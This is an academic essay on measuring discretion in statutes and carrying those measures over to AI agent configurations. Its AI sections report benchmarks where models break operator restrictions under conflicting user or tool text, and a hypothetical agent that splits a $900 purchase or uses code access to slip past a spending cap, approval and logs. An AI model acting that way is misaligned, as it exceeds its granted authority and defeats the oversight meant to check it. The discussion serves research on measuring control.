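Nobody can count *A*, because an AI agent that runs code has no finite list of actions. Even "place an order" could be counted as one action, or as one for every combination of supplier, product and quantity. The pyramid of decisions posed the same problem for statutes.

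Other work divides authority more coarsely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes it as four sets: the data a system may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) starts from a set of authorised tasks and gives each class of task a number between 0 and 1 for how much of it the AI system may handle. Azevedo notes that if the set can vary and nothing requires it to cover valuable tasks, the mathematically best arrangement may delegate only the few tasks the system already does well. Someone choosing tasks for a discretion index could similarly make an AI agent look better than it is by including only tasks it does well.

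The most workable version is probably a fixed list of tasks for one line of work. A coder could take 50 purchasing tasks, including some that no configuration is likely to mention, and mark each one "may do alone", "must ask" or "may not do". If the invented AI agent may do 30 of them alone, its ratio is 0.60, however the company lays out its instructions. But the score applies only to purchasing, a restriction much like the one Huber and Shipan accepted. The coder also needs more judgement, since she has to decide what the configuration implies for every task.

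### Existing measures and borrowed theory

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an index like Epstein and O'Halloran's for AI agents. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on authority where capabilities are very unequal, lists them among its references, but the two fields have little connection.

The method most similar to this index is that of Cihon and colleagues, who drew on the autonomy levels used for cars and other machines. They read the code that connects a model to its tools, without running it, and rate five attributes at three levels each: the actions available, the environment, how far the programmer fixes the sequence of interactions, how often the system consults a person, and how easily people can monitor it. Of the ten applications they rated, seven never consulted the user, and seven ran with access to both the internet and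 the local machine. Because the method assigns levels instead of dividing one count by another, splitting a line in two does not change the result. But adding a standing instruction that forbids orders above $500 would probably not change the ratings either.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a single scale with five levels. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the system's capabilities, much as Epstein and O'Halloran treat discretion as a choice Congress makes.

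Research on AI delegation borrows heavily from principal–agent theory, including its roles. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal, on whose behalf an AI agent acts, from the owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. For example, a customer might be able to revoke the AI agent's authority while a vendor can switch it off. When one AI agent delegates part of a job to another, the immediate delegator may not be the principal, and some of the provisions a coder would count may have no human author.

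Researchers have also borrowed the theory's account of how delegation goes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies the idea that agents know things their principals don't, and argues that opaque models widen the gap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more cautious about the parallel, arguing that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they can still be misaligned in other ways. Park draws on the economics of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that nobody can specify every contingency in advance. The outcome then depends on who has the right to decide the remaining cases, which for an AI agent are the ones its configuration doesn't cover.

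Park also cites a result by the economist Wouter Dessein that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Epstein and O'Halloran tested a similar idea when they compared discretion under divided and unified government. For AI agents, the equivalent prediction would be that operators write tighter configurations for models they trust less. Testing it would require comparable scores for many configurations, but this research does not use political science's methods for producing such scores.

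## Whether constraints add up

Comparable scores for many configurations would need a rule for combining limits of different kinds, such as a spending cap and a duty to report. The statutory index has such a rule, and it contains two claims that are easy to run together: that constraints remove a share of whatever authority a law delegates, and that every type removes the same share. For a law with *n* of the fourteen types, the formula becomes

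*d* = *r*(1 − *n*/14) = *r* − *n*(*r*/14)

so each type removes *r*/14, whichever type it is and however many others the law already has.

At the average delegation ratio of 0.28, *r*/14 is 0.02. A law with that ratio would therefore score 0.26, well above the mean of 0.18, whether its only constraint was a yearly report or a requirement that Congress approve every decision. Someone can accept the cup analogy and still reject this result, because the analogy gives no reason to think that each constraint removes the same amount of discretion.

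### Equal weights and the factor analysis

Epstein and O'Halloran defend the equal weights with a factor analysis. The data can be laid out as a table with a row for each law, a column for each type of constraint, and a yes or no in every cell. Some types appear together more often than they would by chance. A factor analysis tests whether a single unseen variable (here, perhaps, how much Congress wanted to control the agency) could account for all the overlap. It estimates a loading for each type, which is the correlation between that type and the unseen variable. The squared loading is the share of the type's variation that the variable explains, and the remainder is the type's "uniqueness".

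The fourteen loadings range from 0.26 to 0.54. Epstein and O'Halloran interpret this as a single dimension of constraint, so they count the types of constraint without weighting them. Counting types is a reasonable way to estimate the wish to control the agency if each type is a sign of that same wish. Teachers likewise add up the right answers on a spelling test without weighting the words, because they take each answer as a sign of the same ability.

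The numbers support this only weakly. The squared loadings run from 0.07 to 0.29, and the uniqueness figures imply that the common factor explains about 15 percent of the variation in the fourteen types, with the rest particular to each type. Under a one-factor model, the correlation between two types equals the product of their loadings, so no pair should correlate above 0.29. A reader who knows that a law requires consultation can therefore infer very little about whether it also has a spending limit.

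Epstein and O'Halloran also report a test of one factor against more than one. The 14 types form 91 pairs, so the model has to reproduce 91 correlations from 14 loadings, which leaves 77 degrees of freedom. If one factor were enough, the test statistic would average about 77. It was 170.82, and a value that high would then occur by chance less than once in a million tries. This is usually read as evidence against a single dimension.

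That reading needs some caution, because the test assumes variables that follow a bell curve and these are yes-or-no items. Two such items cannot correlate strongly if one is common and the other rare. Rulemaking requirements appear in 79 percent of the laws and direct oversight in 7 percent, so the correlation between them cannot exceed 0.14, even if every law with direct oversight also has rulemaking requirements. Some of the loadings are therefore low partly because those types of constraint are rare. RMSEA, a common measure of misfit that adjusts for sample size, is about 0.07 for the 257 laws, which many researchers would tolerate. A single factor is probably a fair but weak first approximation of which constraints occur together.

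But even a perfect fit would not justify the weights, because the analysis uses only data on which constraints occur together in laws. Cars with side airbags are also more likely to have heated seats, and a single factor, such as the car's price, might explain both, but that doesn't mean heated seats save as many lives as airbags. Congress could attach a reporting requirement and an approval requirement to exactly the same laws, and the approval requirement might still take away twenty times as much discretion.

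Even if the loadings did settle the matter, they would not give equal weights. A standard way of estimating a single factor weights each item by its loading divided by its uniqueness. Under that method, the type with the highest loading would count almost three times as much as the type with the lowest.

A better defence of equal weights is that they often do little harm when a researcher compares many laws. Suppose the true weights varied so widely that their standard deviation equalled their mean, with some types counting for almost nothing and a few for three times the average. If the types correlate at about 0.15 on average, as the loadings imply, and the true weights are unrelated to which types occur together, a plain count would still correlate at almost 0.9 with the correctly weighted sum. That is good enough for testing whether scores fall under divided government, but much less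 useful for measuring how much discretion one particular act leaves, because that act's only constraint may be the approval requirement.

Limits that fit no category on the checklist have a weight of zero. The 1961 appropriation for the Inter-American aid program has the highest possible score, 1.00. But Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, found that the statute forbids lending the money at interest rates above the legal rate in the borrowing country, or at rates that the Inter-American Development Bank considers excessive. This restricts what the program can do with half a billion dollars, but it concerns the substance of the loans rather than procedure, so even careful coding would not count it as a constraint.

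### Variety or frequency

The index also counts each type of constraint only once. Bolton and Thrower point out that a bill with a hundred time limits gets a lower constraint score than a bill with one time limit and one reporting requirement. On the fourteen-item checklist, the first bill has a constraint ratio of 0.07 and the second has 0.14.

Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2023) discuss this objection most fully in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*. They trace the two ways of counting to two views of what legislators do. In the "toolbox perspective", legislators pick from a fixed set of controls, and each control they pick applies to the whole law. This view goes with the constraint ratio, which for EU laws is the number of types present divided by 12. In the "design perspective", legislators attach as many limits as they like to particular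 powers. This view goes with the constraint frequency ratio, the total number of constraints, including repeats, divided by the number of provisions.

Their example is an early European regulation against carriers that charged different rates for the same goods on the same route depending on the goods' country of origin or destination. The Commission could postpone a deadline for new transport documents only after consulting the Council, and could penalise carriers only after consulting the member states concerned. Both constraints are consultation requirements, but they apply to quite different powers. Without the duty to consult before imposing penalties, the Commission would have had more freedom, but the constraint ratio would have been the same.

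To see how often the choice matters, Franchino and colleagues computed both ratios for two existing collections of major EU laws, 158 from 1958–1993 and 276 from 1985–2016, dropping duplicates. For limits on the Commission the two ratios correlate at 0.70, and for limits on national authorities at only 0.44. The agreement is weaker in the newer collection, at 0.57 and 0.38. A researcher studying national authorities could therefore reach different conclusions just by switching from one ratio to the other. Some laws look tightly constrained on one measure and loose on the other:

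| Law | Constraints it contains | Constraint ratio | Constraint frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives on nurses and midwives | One type, used many times | 0.08 | 0.36–0.38 |
| Regulation setting up an infrastructure fund | Seven types, about once each | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Directive 2013/36, on banks | Seven types, 22 uses in 551 provisions | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The nurses and midwives directives set out detailed conditions, such as minimum years of schooling and hours of training, for one country to recognise another's qualifications. These conditions all fall under rulemaking requirements, so they count only once. Conversely, the banking directive has the highest constraint ratio among the laws but a below-average frequency ratio.

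Franchino and colleagues prefer frequency. They argue that legislators who require a committee's consent for two powers want more control than legislators who require it for one, and only a count of every use picks this up. They also think the constraint ratio overstates control in long laws. A law with hundreds of provisions is likely to contain one example of most types somewhere, and each new type adds 0.08 whether the law has 10 provisions or 551. With only 12 types, the ratio can take just 13 values, and in practice it took eight. A coder who wrongly records one new type moves the score by 0.08, while the same mistake usually moves the frequency ratio by less, since 92 percent of the laws have more than 12 provisions. (A coarse scale also gives software less to work with, and the article goes on to assess programs that find constraints automatically.)

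The argument about repeated constraints is convincing, but the argument about long laws is less so. The gap between the two ratios grows with the number of provisions (the correlation is 0.66 for national authorities and 0.59 for the Commission), but this would happen whether the constraint ratio overstated control in long laws or the frequency ratio understated it. Franchino and colleagues say only that they are "inclined to argue" for overstatement.

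A single constraint can also cover an entire law. *Measuring actual discretion of the European Commission* (Gastinger and Heldt, 2022) uses the discretion index to study an EU development fund. According to Franchino and colleagues, the paper separates "universal" constraints, which affect the whole act, from "specific" ones, which apply to particular powers. The fund's regulation ended in 2020, and that one date limited everything in it. The regulation also let the European Parliament and the Council revoke the Commission's power to adopt certain further rules in four areas of cooperation. The Commission would have been freer if they could have revoked it in only two, so the number of specific constraints matters here.

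Neither ratio handles both kinds of constraint. An expiry date in a law with 551 provisions adds 0.083 to the constraint ratio and 0.002 to the frequency ratio, although it will eventually remove all the authority the law grants. A coder could instead list the constraints that apply to each grant of authority. The expiry date would then appear beside every grant and a consultation duty beside one or two. This takes more work and still doesn't show how much authority each constraint removes. Franchino and colleagues concede in a note that constraints do not restrict executives equally, but they find weights "far from straightforward in practice" and see no sign that wrong weights would harm one ratio more than the other. Counting every use therefore still gives the yearly report the same weight as the approval requirement.

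### How two constraints combine

Even with correct weights, adding up the constraints might give the wrong answer, because a constraint's effect can depend on what else the law contains. Suppose an unconstrained agency would take 40 out-of-scope acts a year, meaning acts beyond what the legislature wanted to allow. Public hearings alone would cut these to 20, and so would a right of appeal alone. Their combined effect depends on which acts each one stops.

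| How the constraints relate | Out-of-scope acts left with both | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | Hearings stop 20 bad rules, and appeals stop 20 bad decisions in individual cases |
| Multiplicative | 10 | Appeals stop half of the acts that get past the hearings |
| Redundant | 20 | The same trade association uses both, and blocks the same 20 acts either way |

A researcher who studied laws with only one of the constraints would find the same effect in all three cases. The index can represent only the additive case. If these were the only two types of constraint on the checklist, the index would subtract half of the delegated authority for each, and all of it for a law with both.

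Epstein and O'Halloran's account of fire alarms suggests a fourth possibility, in which a duty to consult and a right of appeal depend on each other. Groups that hear of an agency's plans may achieve little if they cannot appeal, and groups that can appeal may never learn that they have reason to unless the agency consults them. Each constraint alone might leave the agency 38 of the 40 acts, while both together leave it 10. If constraints work like this, counting them understates the effect of two that depend on each other, and overstates the effect of a long list that includes only one of the two.

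The size of the weights affects how much it matters whether constraints are added or multiplied. If each type of constraint removes a fourteenth of what the others leave, a law with four types keeps 74 percent of its delegated authority, against 71 percent when the effects add. Most laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample have close to four types, so the sample's averages would hardly change. But the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990, with twelve types, would keep 41 percent instead of 14, and its score would rise from 0.023 to 0.066.

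When constraints have unequal weights, the gap is large even for short lists. If an approval requirement removes 90 percent of an agency's authority and a reporting requirement removes 5 percent of the rest, the agency keeps 9.5 percent. The index would put this at 86 percent.

### Limits on an AI agent

In the invented purchasing example, the company could cap spending by telling the AI agent in its standing instructions never to spend more than $500 on an order, or by setting the payment system to refuse larger orders. Only the payment setting is an enforced limit. A coder would put either one under spending limits and add 1/14 to *f*, and would add the same 1/14 if the company used both.

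Once the payment system has the cap, the instruction is redundant for a single order of $600. But an AI agent trying to buy a $900 printer could order it in two parts at $450 each, if the supplier agrees, and software that checks one order at a time would let both through. An instruction not to split purchases might prevent this, if the model follows it. The payment system blocks single orders over the cap and the instruction covers some of the cases the system's programmer overlooked, so together they can prevent more overspending than either can alone.

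The log of purchases works only in combination with somebody who reads it, notices the problem, and can cancel the order or withdraw the AI agent's authority. An unread log has no direct effect, but it still raises *f* by 1/14 and lowers the example's *d* by about 0.03. Statutory reports can go unread too, but a report to Congress usually has a named recipient, such as a committee, and groups outside government can sometimes get hold of it. A log may have no reader at all before the company deletes it.

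A new grant of authority can also make old limits idle. Suppose the company lets the AI agent run code, and the code can reach the company's bank directly. The AI agent can now pay a supplier without going through the payment system, so the cap no longer binds it. The same route might bypass the manager's approval and the purchase log. The earlier score of 0.28 for this configuration counts all five limits. If those three are idle, *f* should fall to 2/14 and *d* should be 0.37. A coder would have to check the settings to see which accounts the code can reach, and therefore whether the limits are idle.

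Counting every use makes the layout problem slightly worse. The purchasing configuration has 5 limits among 20 provisions, so its constraint frequency ratio is 0.25. After the tidying, which split each limit into two shorter lines, 10 of the 32 provisions count as limits and the ratio is 0.31, although nobody has added a limit. If the frequency ratio replaces *f* in the formula, the score falls from 0.30 to 0.17, a drop of 43 percent, compared with 37 percent using the original *f*.

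### Instructions that conflict

Two provisions of a configuration can contradict each other. For example, the operator says to answer in English and the user asks for French, or the operator requires a manager's approval and a supplier writes in an email that the manager has waived it. If both provisions are limits, they can raise *f* by 2/14 even though at most one can take effect. An agency that finds a contradiction in a statute can ask its lawyers, and a court can settle the question for everyone. An AI agent has to resolve the contradiction immediately, and may resolve it differently next time.

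Developers train models to rank instructions by source, putting the operator's standing instructions first, then the user's request, then text that a tool returns, such as a web page. In one of several 2026 tests of this ranking, *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose, and gave them to eight models. When a model received only one instruction of a pair, it complied at least 94 percent of the time. When the operator's instruction and the user's conflicted, the share of replies that followed the operator ranged from 10 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 96 percent for the highest-scoring model. An operator's instruction can therefore seem almost as dependable as an enforced limit when tested alone, yet fail most of the time when the user's instruction conflicts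 with it.

As a control in the same experiment, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message, to see which one the model followed when neither had higher rank. Compared with this control, Gemma-4-31B followed the operator's instruction 45 percentage points more often when it arrived as a standing instruction, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 percentage points less often. The experiment used open-weight models with at most 31 billion parameters, and the instructions concerned format, wording and style so that software could check the replies. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether conflicts about safety would produce the same results.

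For limits that look more like those on a statutory checklist, the best evidence comes from McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*. They work at HiddenLayer, a security company, and tested 32 configurations of commercial and open-weight models, running each scenario five times. In one set of scenarios the operator imposed a restriction and the user asked for something that would break it. Compliance depended heavily on what the operator had restricted:

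| The operator's restriction | Mean compliance when the user's request conflicts |
|---|---|
| Stay on permitted topics | 97.1% |
| Use a tool only with permitted details or targets | 91.5% |
| Do not use one named tool | 89.5% |
| Do not use any tool except those named | 70.4% |
| Do not use any tool | 53.2% |

The ban on all tools would remove the most authority if models obeyed it, but they broke it nearly half the time. A company that wants an AI agent to use no tools can avoid this problem by not connecting any. The index gives the same score to a written ban as to leaving the tools unconnected.

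Overall compliance varied widely between models, from 32.9 to 97.8 percent, and GPT 5.4 at its medium setting obeyed every restriction on tools. When the conflicting text came from a tool's output instead of the user, mean compliance fell from 84.6 to 69.6 percent, though Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the text every time. Both developers have since released stronger models. The problem may be small for the best models when conflicts are this plain, but an index based only on the configuration would give all 32 models the same score.

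McCauley and colleagues also varied how firmly the operator stated a restriction. On 99 scenarios, adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised mean compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 percent. When the operator also dictated the exact refusal, mean compliance fell to 85.0 percent. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6 to 41.1 percent, while Qwen 3 235B improved. As McCauley and colleagues note, a model now failed if it kept the rule but worded its refusal differently, so the drop doesn't prove that the extra demand weakened the original rule. To find out, a tester would need to score compliance with the rule and the wording of the refusal separately.

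Real configurations can contain more than two conflicting instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's standing instructions, each user's settings, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Five levels form ten pairs, and the model has to rank every pair correctly. Testing all ten would still leave gaps. If a model follows A over B, B over C, and C over A, those results don't show what it does when all three arrive together. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), which runs 1,080 scenarios with up to five incompatible options on 14 open-weight models, makes the general point that results from pairs alone cannot determine what happens among three or more instructions. It also finds that in two families of Qwen models, giving an instruction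 the operator's rank does not protect it if it comes first in the conversation.

A harder test puts the ranks in the text. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), each instruction in a message can carry a number, and when two instructions conflict, the model must obey the one with the lower number. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the results for ten leading models on 853 tasks with up to twelve levels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7 percent right. GPT-5.4 got 39.5 percent, although it scores above 99 percent on tests with two levels. Few operators number their instructions this way, so the low scores may overstate the trouble in ordinary use, but they do show that results on two-level tests are a poor guide to how well a model handles up to twelve.

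### Randomising the constraints

These results make the case against adding up constraints look stronger for AI agents than for government agencies. A good reply is that a company can measure how an AI agent's constraints combine. It can give the agent the same instructions a thousand times with different limits attached and watch what the agent does under each version, which Congress cannot do with a law.

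For the purchasing agent, the company would build a copy of its purchasing system with pretend suppliers and pretend money. It would keep the model, the eight grants and the set of tasks fixed. The five limits and the permission to run code would each become a switch, making six switches and 64 possible settings. Before each run, the company would randomly set each switch on or off. Each run would contain one task that offers a chance to overstep, such as a supplier's offer of a discount for paying outside the normal system. Software would record whether the agent took it.

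Because every switch is set at random, the runs with a spending cap should differ from those without one only in the cap. Every run also helps to estimate the effects of all six switches. About half of the 6,400 runs have the cap, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is at most about 1.3 percentage points. The standard error for how two switches combine is twice as large, at most about 2.5 points, because that comparison splits the runs into four groups.

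Suppose the AI agent oversteps in 40 of every 100 runs with neither the cap nor the manager's approval, and in 20 with either one alone. With both, it would overstep in 0 runs if the effects add, 10 if they multiply and 20 if they are redundant. The experiment would also reveal limits that have little effect. If the cap halves overstepping when the agent lacks permission to run code, but hardly reduces it when the agent has that permission, then the agent can get around the cap by running code.

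The company could then replace the guess in *f* with a measurement. If both limits together reduce overstepping from 40 runs to 10, they have removed 75 percent of it, whereas the value in the index would be 2/14, or 14 percent. But overstepping is only part of what the index is meant to measure. A limit can also rule out choices the company would have been happy with, so the company should include some tasks with several acceptable solutions and check how many the AI agent can still use.

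Researchers have built parts of this design. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested each instruction alone, in conflict with another, and with its rank removed. McCauley and colleagues varied the firmness of restrictions and the wording of requests, and included 365 scenarios without conflicts to check that models could do the underlying tasks. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) runs each task with and without a contradictory lower-ranked instruction, across 78,894 test cases, so that any fall in performance is due to the added instruction. But each study tests only one higher-ranking requirement at a time. To measure how a cap, an approval rule and a log work together, researchers would need to switch several limits on and off in the same runs.

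Approval rules and logs are harder to test because their effect depends on people. The company could write a program to play the manager, but a program that checks every order carefully would make approval look more effective than it is with a tired manager who clicks "yes". It could use its real managers instead, but then it could do far fewer runs. Rare acts are also hard to test. If the AI agent would do something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, there is a slightly better than even chance that 6,400 runs would never include it, and then the experiment could not show which limit would have prevented it.

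The weights would also apply only to one model and one line of work. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B gave opposite results on whether an operator's rank matters, so a company that changed models would have to measure its instructions again. The enforced cap would need less re-measuring, since a payment system that refuses orders above $500 refuses them whichever model places them.

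## Whether longer texts mean tighter control

A word count needs no rule for combining constraints, such as one for weighing a spending cap against a duty to report. It rests only on the assumption that legislators who write more leave less for an agency to decide. Huber and Shipan knew this assumption needed defending, and they chose their cases and checks with the likely objections in mind.

### Counting words about Medicaid

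*Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001), an article that preceded the book, shows how the words are counted. The researchers collected the laws on medical care for Medicaid patients that 48 American states passed in 1995–96, leaving out appropriations. They searched a legal database for "Medicaid", "medical assistance" and local names such as MediCal, cut passages on other subjects, and counted the new words with a word processor. They preferred new words to total words because some states reprint a whole law when they amend it, while others print only the change. The two counts correlate at 0.83.

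Huber and colleagues say they would ideally have coded what each law did, but the states had added more than 1.1 million words. State totals ranged from 216 words in South Dakota to 277,496 in California and averaged 24,681.

To check that longer laws were more specific, they read dozens of them. Their main example is two bills that set up trials of managed care, in which an organisation coordinates a patient's treatment. Alaska's bill has just over 600 words. It requires the health department to run at least two pilot projects, mainly in urban areas, and lets the department decide which patients must take part. The Massachusetts bill covers similar projects in more than 3,000 words. It specifies who must enrol and how, who may be refused, where clinics should be, how to notify patients and what school clinics should do. The Massachusetts bill clearly leaves its agency fewer decisions, but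 two bills can't show that longer laws are generally more specific.

In their book, Huber and Shipan also checked what the extra words were about. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* explains that they separated policy language from procedural language and considered policy language the tighter limit. According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, an anonymous set of student notes on the book, longer statutes generally contained more policy language than procedural language. States that wrote a lot about patients also wrote a lot about doctors and hospitals, and the results for European labour laws were similar.

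That last pattern has two possible explanations. A legislature that distrusts an agency may give it detailed orders on every aspect of a programme. But wordy drafters would also write at length about both patients and providers.

Choosing Medicaid held the subject constant and also helped Huber and colleagues deal with other objections. Every state had a reason to act, because Medicaid payments had risen from $47.7 billion in 1987 to $152.9 billion in 1996. The parties also disagreed about Medicaid, so a legislature facing a governor of the other party had reason to worry.

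They also conceded that a high word count might reflect more policy change rather than more control, so they adjusted for each state's Medicaid spending per person and considered whether party control had recently changed. They found that legislatures wrote more when both chambers opposed the governor, when legislators were better paid (their measure of professional capacity), and when the legislature had no power to veto agency rules. General wordiness would not explain why length depends on the governor's party, so this is decent evidence that some of the extra words reflect a wish for control.

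A statute's length does not show that most of its words limit discretion. California accounts for nearly a quarter of all the words in the sample, which Huber and colleagues attribute partly to its passing laws for individual counties, for instance to authorise new managed care organisations. These authorisations add a lot of words, but those words create new powers.

### Complexity and new powers

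A complex subject needs more words whether or not the legislature wants control. It also gives legislators a reason to delegate, since they know less about it than the agency does. Complexity can therefore push length and discretion up together, while the wish for control pushes them apart:

wish for control → more words

wish for control → less discretion

complex subject → more words

complex subject → more delegation → more discretion

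Suppose that the wish for control and the complexity of the subject vary independently across laws, and put every quantity on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1. The wish for control raises length by *a* and lowers discretion by *c*. Complexity raises length by *b* and raises discretion by *g*. The correlation between length and discretion is then

*ρ* = *bg* − *ac*

If *a* and *b* are both 0.6 and *c* and *g* are both 0.5, the correlation is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. Legislators in this example use words to limit agencies, but a scholar who compared length with discretion across subjects would find no relationship. If complexity mattered a little more, longer laws would go with more discretion. Among laws on one subject, complexity hardly varies, so the *bg* term nearly disappears and the relationship is negative, as expected. This is the statistical case for comparing only laws on a single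 subject, as Huber and Shipan do.

Evidence from EU laws suggests that the problem is real. Senninger (2023), in *What makes policy complex?*, asked people in Britain to compare pairs of short passages from these laws and say which was easier to understand. Participants who passed attention checks made 6,962 comparisons. A standard readability formula predicted 67.6 percent of them correctly. A model that used the number of words and the average sentence length predicted 75.2 percent, and adding references to other rules raised this to 77.2 percent, close to the maximum of about 78 percent that was possible given how often readers disagreed. The number of words was the best single predictor, even though Senninger had paired passages of similar length.

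Senninger then used text length, sentence length and ties to other rules to predict the delegation ratio in more than 13,000 EU laws. Together, these measures were consistently but only slightly more accurate than the readability formula or a count of recitals, the opening paragraphs that give a law's reasons. EU researchers often use the recital count to measure complexity.

So one scholar may treat a law's word count as a sign that it leaves little discretion, while another treats it as a sign that the subject is complex and the legislature is therefore likely to delegate. Senninger warns researchers not to measure both complexity and delegation by length, because they would then be using the same measure as both cause and effect.

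Holding the subject constant does not remove the other difficulty, which is that words can grant powers. Consider two invented laws on workplace safety, each 24 words long:

- The agency shall limit benzene in workplace air to one part per million and shall inspect every plant in January and July each year.
- The agency may limit any chemical in workplace air to whatever level it considers safe and may inspect any plant whenever it sees fit.

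The benzene law leaves the agency almost nothing to decide, and the other law leaves it almost everything. A word count would score them the same. Bolton and Thrower consider this the main drawback of measuring length, because delegation and constraint tend to rise together. (Longer laws also tend to contain more types of constraint, so a checklist has its own trouble with length.)

Supporters of word counts can reply that legislators need far fewer words to give an agency power than to specify how the agency should use it. A legislature can hand over a whole subject in a sentence, as Alaska nearly did, while Massachusetts needed pages to settle the details. This is probably true of a typical Medicaid law, but it is less true of a law that creates many separate powers, each with its own definitions and conditions.

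### Drafting customs

Comparisons between countries also raise the possibility that a law's length has little to do with anything its legislators decided. Page's *Law and the Construction of Policy* examined the laws that five national legislatures passed in 2014, excluding budgets, treaties and oddities such as the American laws that name post offices. The table adds an estimate of each country's total output, calculated as the mean length multiplied by the number of laws.

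| Country | Laws | Mean words per law | Total words | Laws with delegating language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23 | 26,002 | 598,000 | 83% |
| France | 50 | 13,420 | 671,000 | 80% |
| US | 103 | 6,129 | 631,000 | No comparable count |
| Germany | 48 | 3,858 | 185,000 | 35% |
| Sweden | 678 | 625 | 424,000 | About 15% |

The average British law is 42 times as long as the average Swedish one, yet Britain's total legislative output for the year is only 1.4 times Sweden's. Much of the difference in average length comes from how the two countries divide their legislation into separate acts. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem in the American states by counting all the new words on a subject, regardless of how many laws contained them.

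Page explains Sweden's short laws by the way its courts read them. Swedish judges can consult the reports and debates that led to a law, so the law itself can leave out much of the detail. In Britain, about fifty specialist lawyers in a government office write nearly all government bills, and the courts pay closer attention to the exact words. Page argues that if customs like these determine how much detail a law contains, and legislators have little control over them, scholars are wrong to treat a vague law as a deliberate grant of discretion.

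In the four European countries, the executive usually drafts the law that gives it power, so a short law often means that ministers are keeping their options open. In the United States, Congress more often writes instructions for a rival, the executive. A 2014 water projects law lets the Secretary of the Army extend a three-year deadline by up to three more years, but only after telling two committees which of the factors listed in the law made the project complex. Page finds that such detailed limits are common in American laws and rare in European ones, although the average British law is four times as long as the average American one.

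The counts of delegating language are also hard to reconcile with the idea that longer laws delegate less power. Britain and France have the longest laws and the highest shares of laws that explicitly delegate power. The comparison is rough, because a longer law has more chances to include a delegating phrase, and French ministers can issue some regulations without parliament's permission. But it does not support ranking countries by the length of their laws.

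A fairer comparison would use laws that do the same thing. EU directives come close to providing this, because each member state must put the same requirements into its own law. In *Leximetrics*, a preliminary draft, Cooter and Ginsburg (2002) measured the length of the national laws behind three directives, and of immigration laws, which EU pressure was also making more alike. They corrected for language by comparing translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which takes 1,272 words in Finnish, 1,741 in English and 1,955 in Dutch.

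| Subject | UK | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for faulty products | 2,699 | 1,490 | 514 |
| Works councils in multinationals | 20,676 | 6,133 | 4,668 |
| Electronic commerce | 7,192 | 2,488 | 1,669 |
| Immigration | 18,916 | 4,101 | 2,262 |

With the subject held roughly constant, British laws are four to eight times as long as Swedish ones, rather than 42 times. That is still a large difference between laws meant to achieve much the same result. Countries that wrote long laws on one subject usually did so on others. Across the countries in the study, the length of laws on works councils has a correlation of 0.74 with the length of laws on immigration and 0.62 with the length of laws on product liability. The correlations involving electronic commerce are much weaker, but several countries had not yet reported their laws.

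Cooter and Ginsburg think drafters add detail when they expect courts or officials to interpret the text in ways the drafters would dislike, not merely out of habit. Drafters have more reason to expect this in some countries than in others. On this view, British laws are long because Parliament cannot count on judges to fill the gaps the way it wants.

One of their findings makes this harder to accept as a full explanation. Before the works council directive took effect, companies could avoid it by reaching private agreements with their workers. Cooter and Ginsburg compared the average length of the agreements governed by each country's law with the length of the law it later passed, and found a correlation of 0.52. Companies and workers have no government agency to control. The correlation may arise because they worry about the same judges as Parliament does, or because their lawyers trained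 in the same national style. The data cannot separate these explanations, and under either one, a scholar would be wrong to read the length of a law as a measure of distrust between legislators and an agency.

### Longer statutes and judges' votes

If longer statutes leave less discretion, the people who apply them should have less room to follow their own views. Randazzo, Waterman and Fix (2011) tested this on American judges in *State Supreme Courts and the Effects of Statutory Constraint*, using Huber and Shipan's measure. They used the logarithm of the word count, reasoning that an extra thousand words clarifies a short statute far more than a very long one. They took cases from 1995 to 1998 that turned on a state statute, and examined whether each judge voted in line with their own ideology. The main results cover 29,429 votes in criminal cases.

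The estimated chance that a conservative judge votes conservatively rises from about 60 percent under the shortest statutes to about 70 percent under the longest, while the chance that a liberal judge votes liberally falls from about 45 to 35 percent. Randazzo and colleagues conclude that detailed statutes restrain liberal judges and make it easier for conservative judges to vote as they prefer, because criminal laws mostly prescribe conservative outcomes.

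The figures look different when they describe how judges voted instead of whether they voted sincerely. Liberal judges vote conservatively about 55 percent of the time under the shortest statutes and 65 percent under the longest, while conservative judges do so 60 and 70 percent of the time. The gap between the two groups is 5 points in both cases. If longer statutes had reduced the judges' discretion, ideology should have mattered less and the gap should have narrowed. Instead, the estimates show both groups voting conservatively about 10 points more often under the longest statutes.

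That could still be a form of control, since legislators who want convictions would welcome it. But the cause may be the seriousness of the crime rather than the length of the statute. Serious crimes may have longer statutes, and judges of all persuasions may be more willing to uphold convictions for them.

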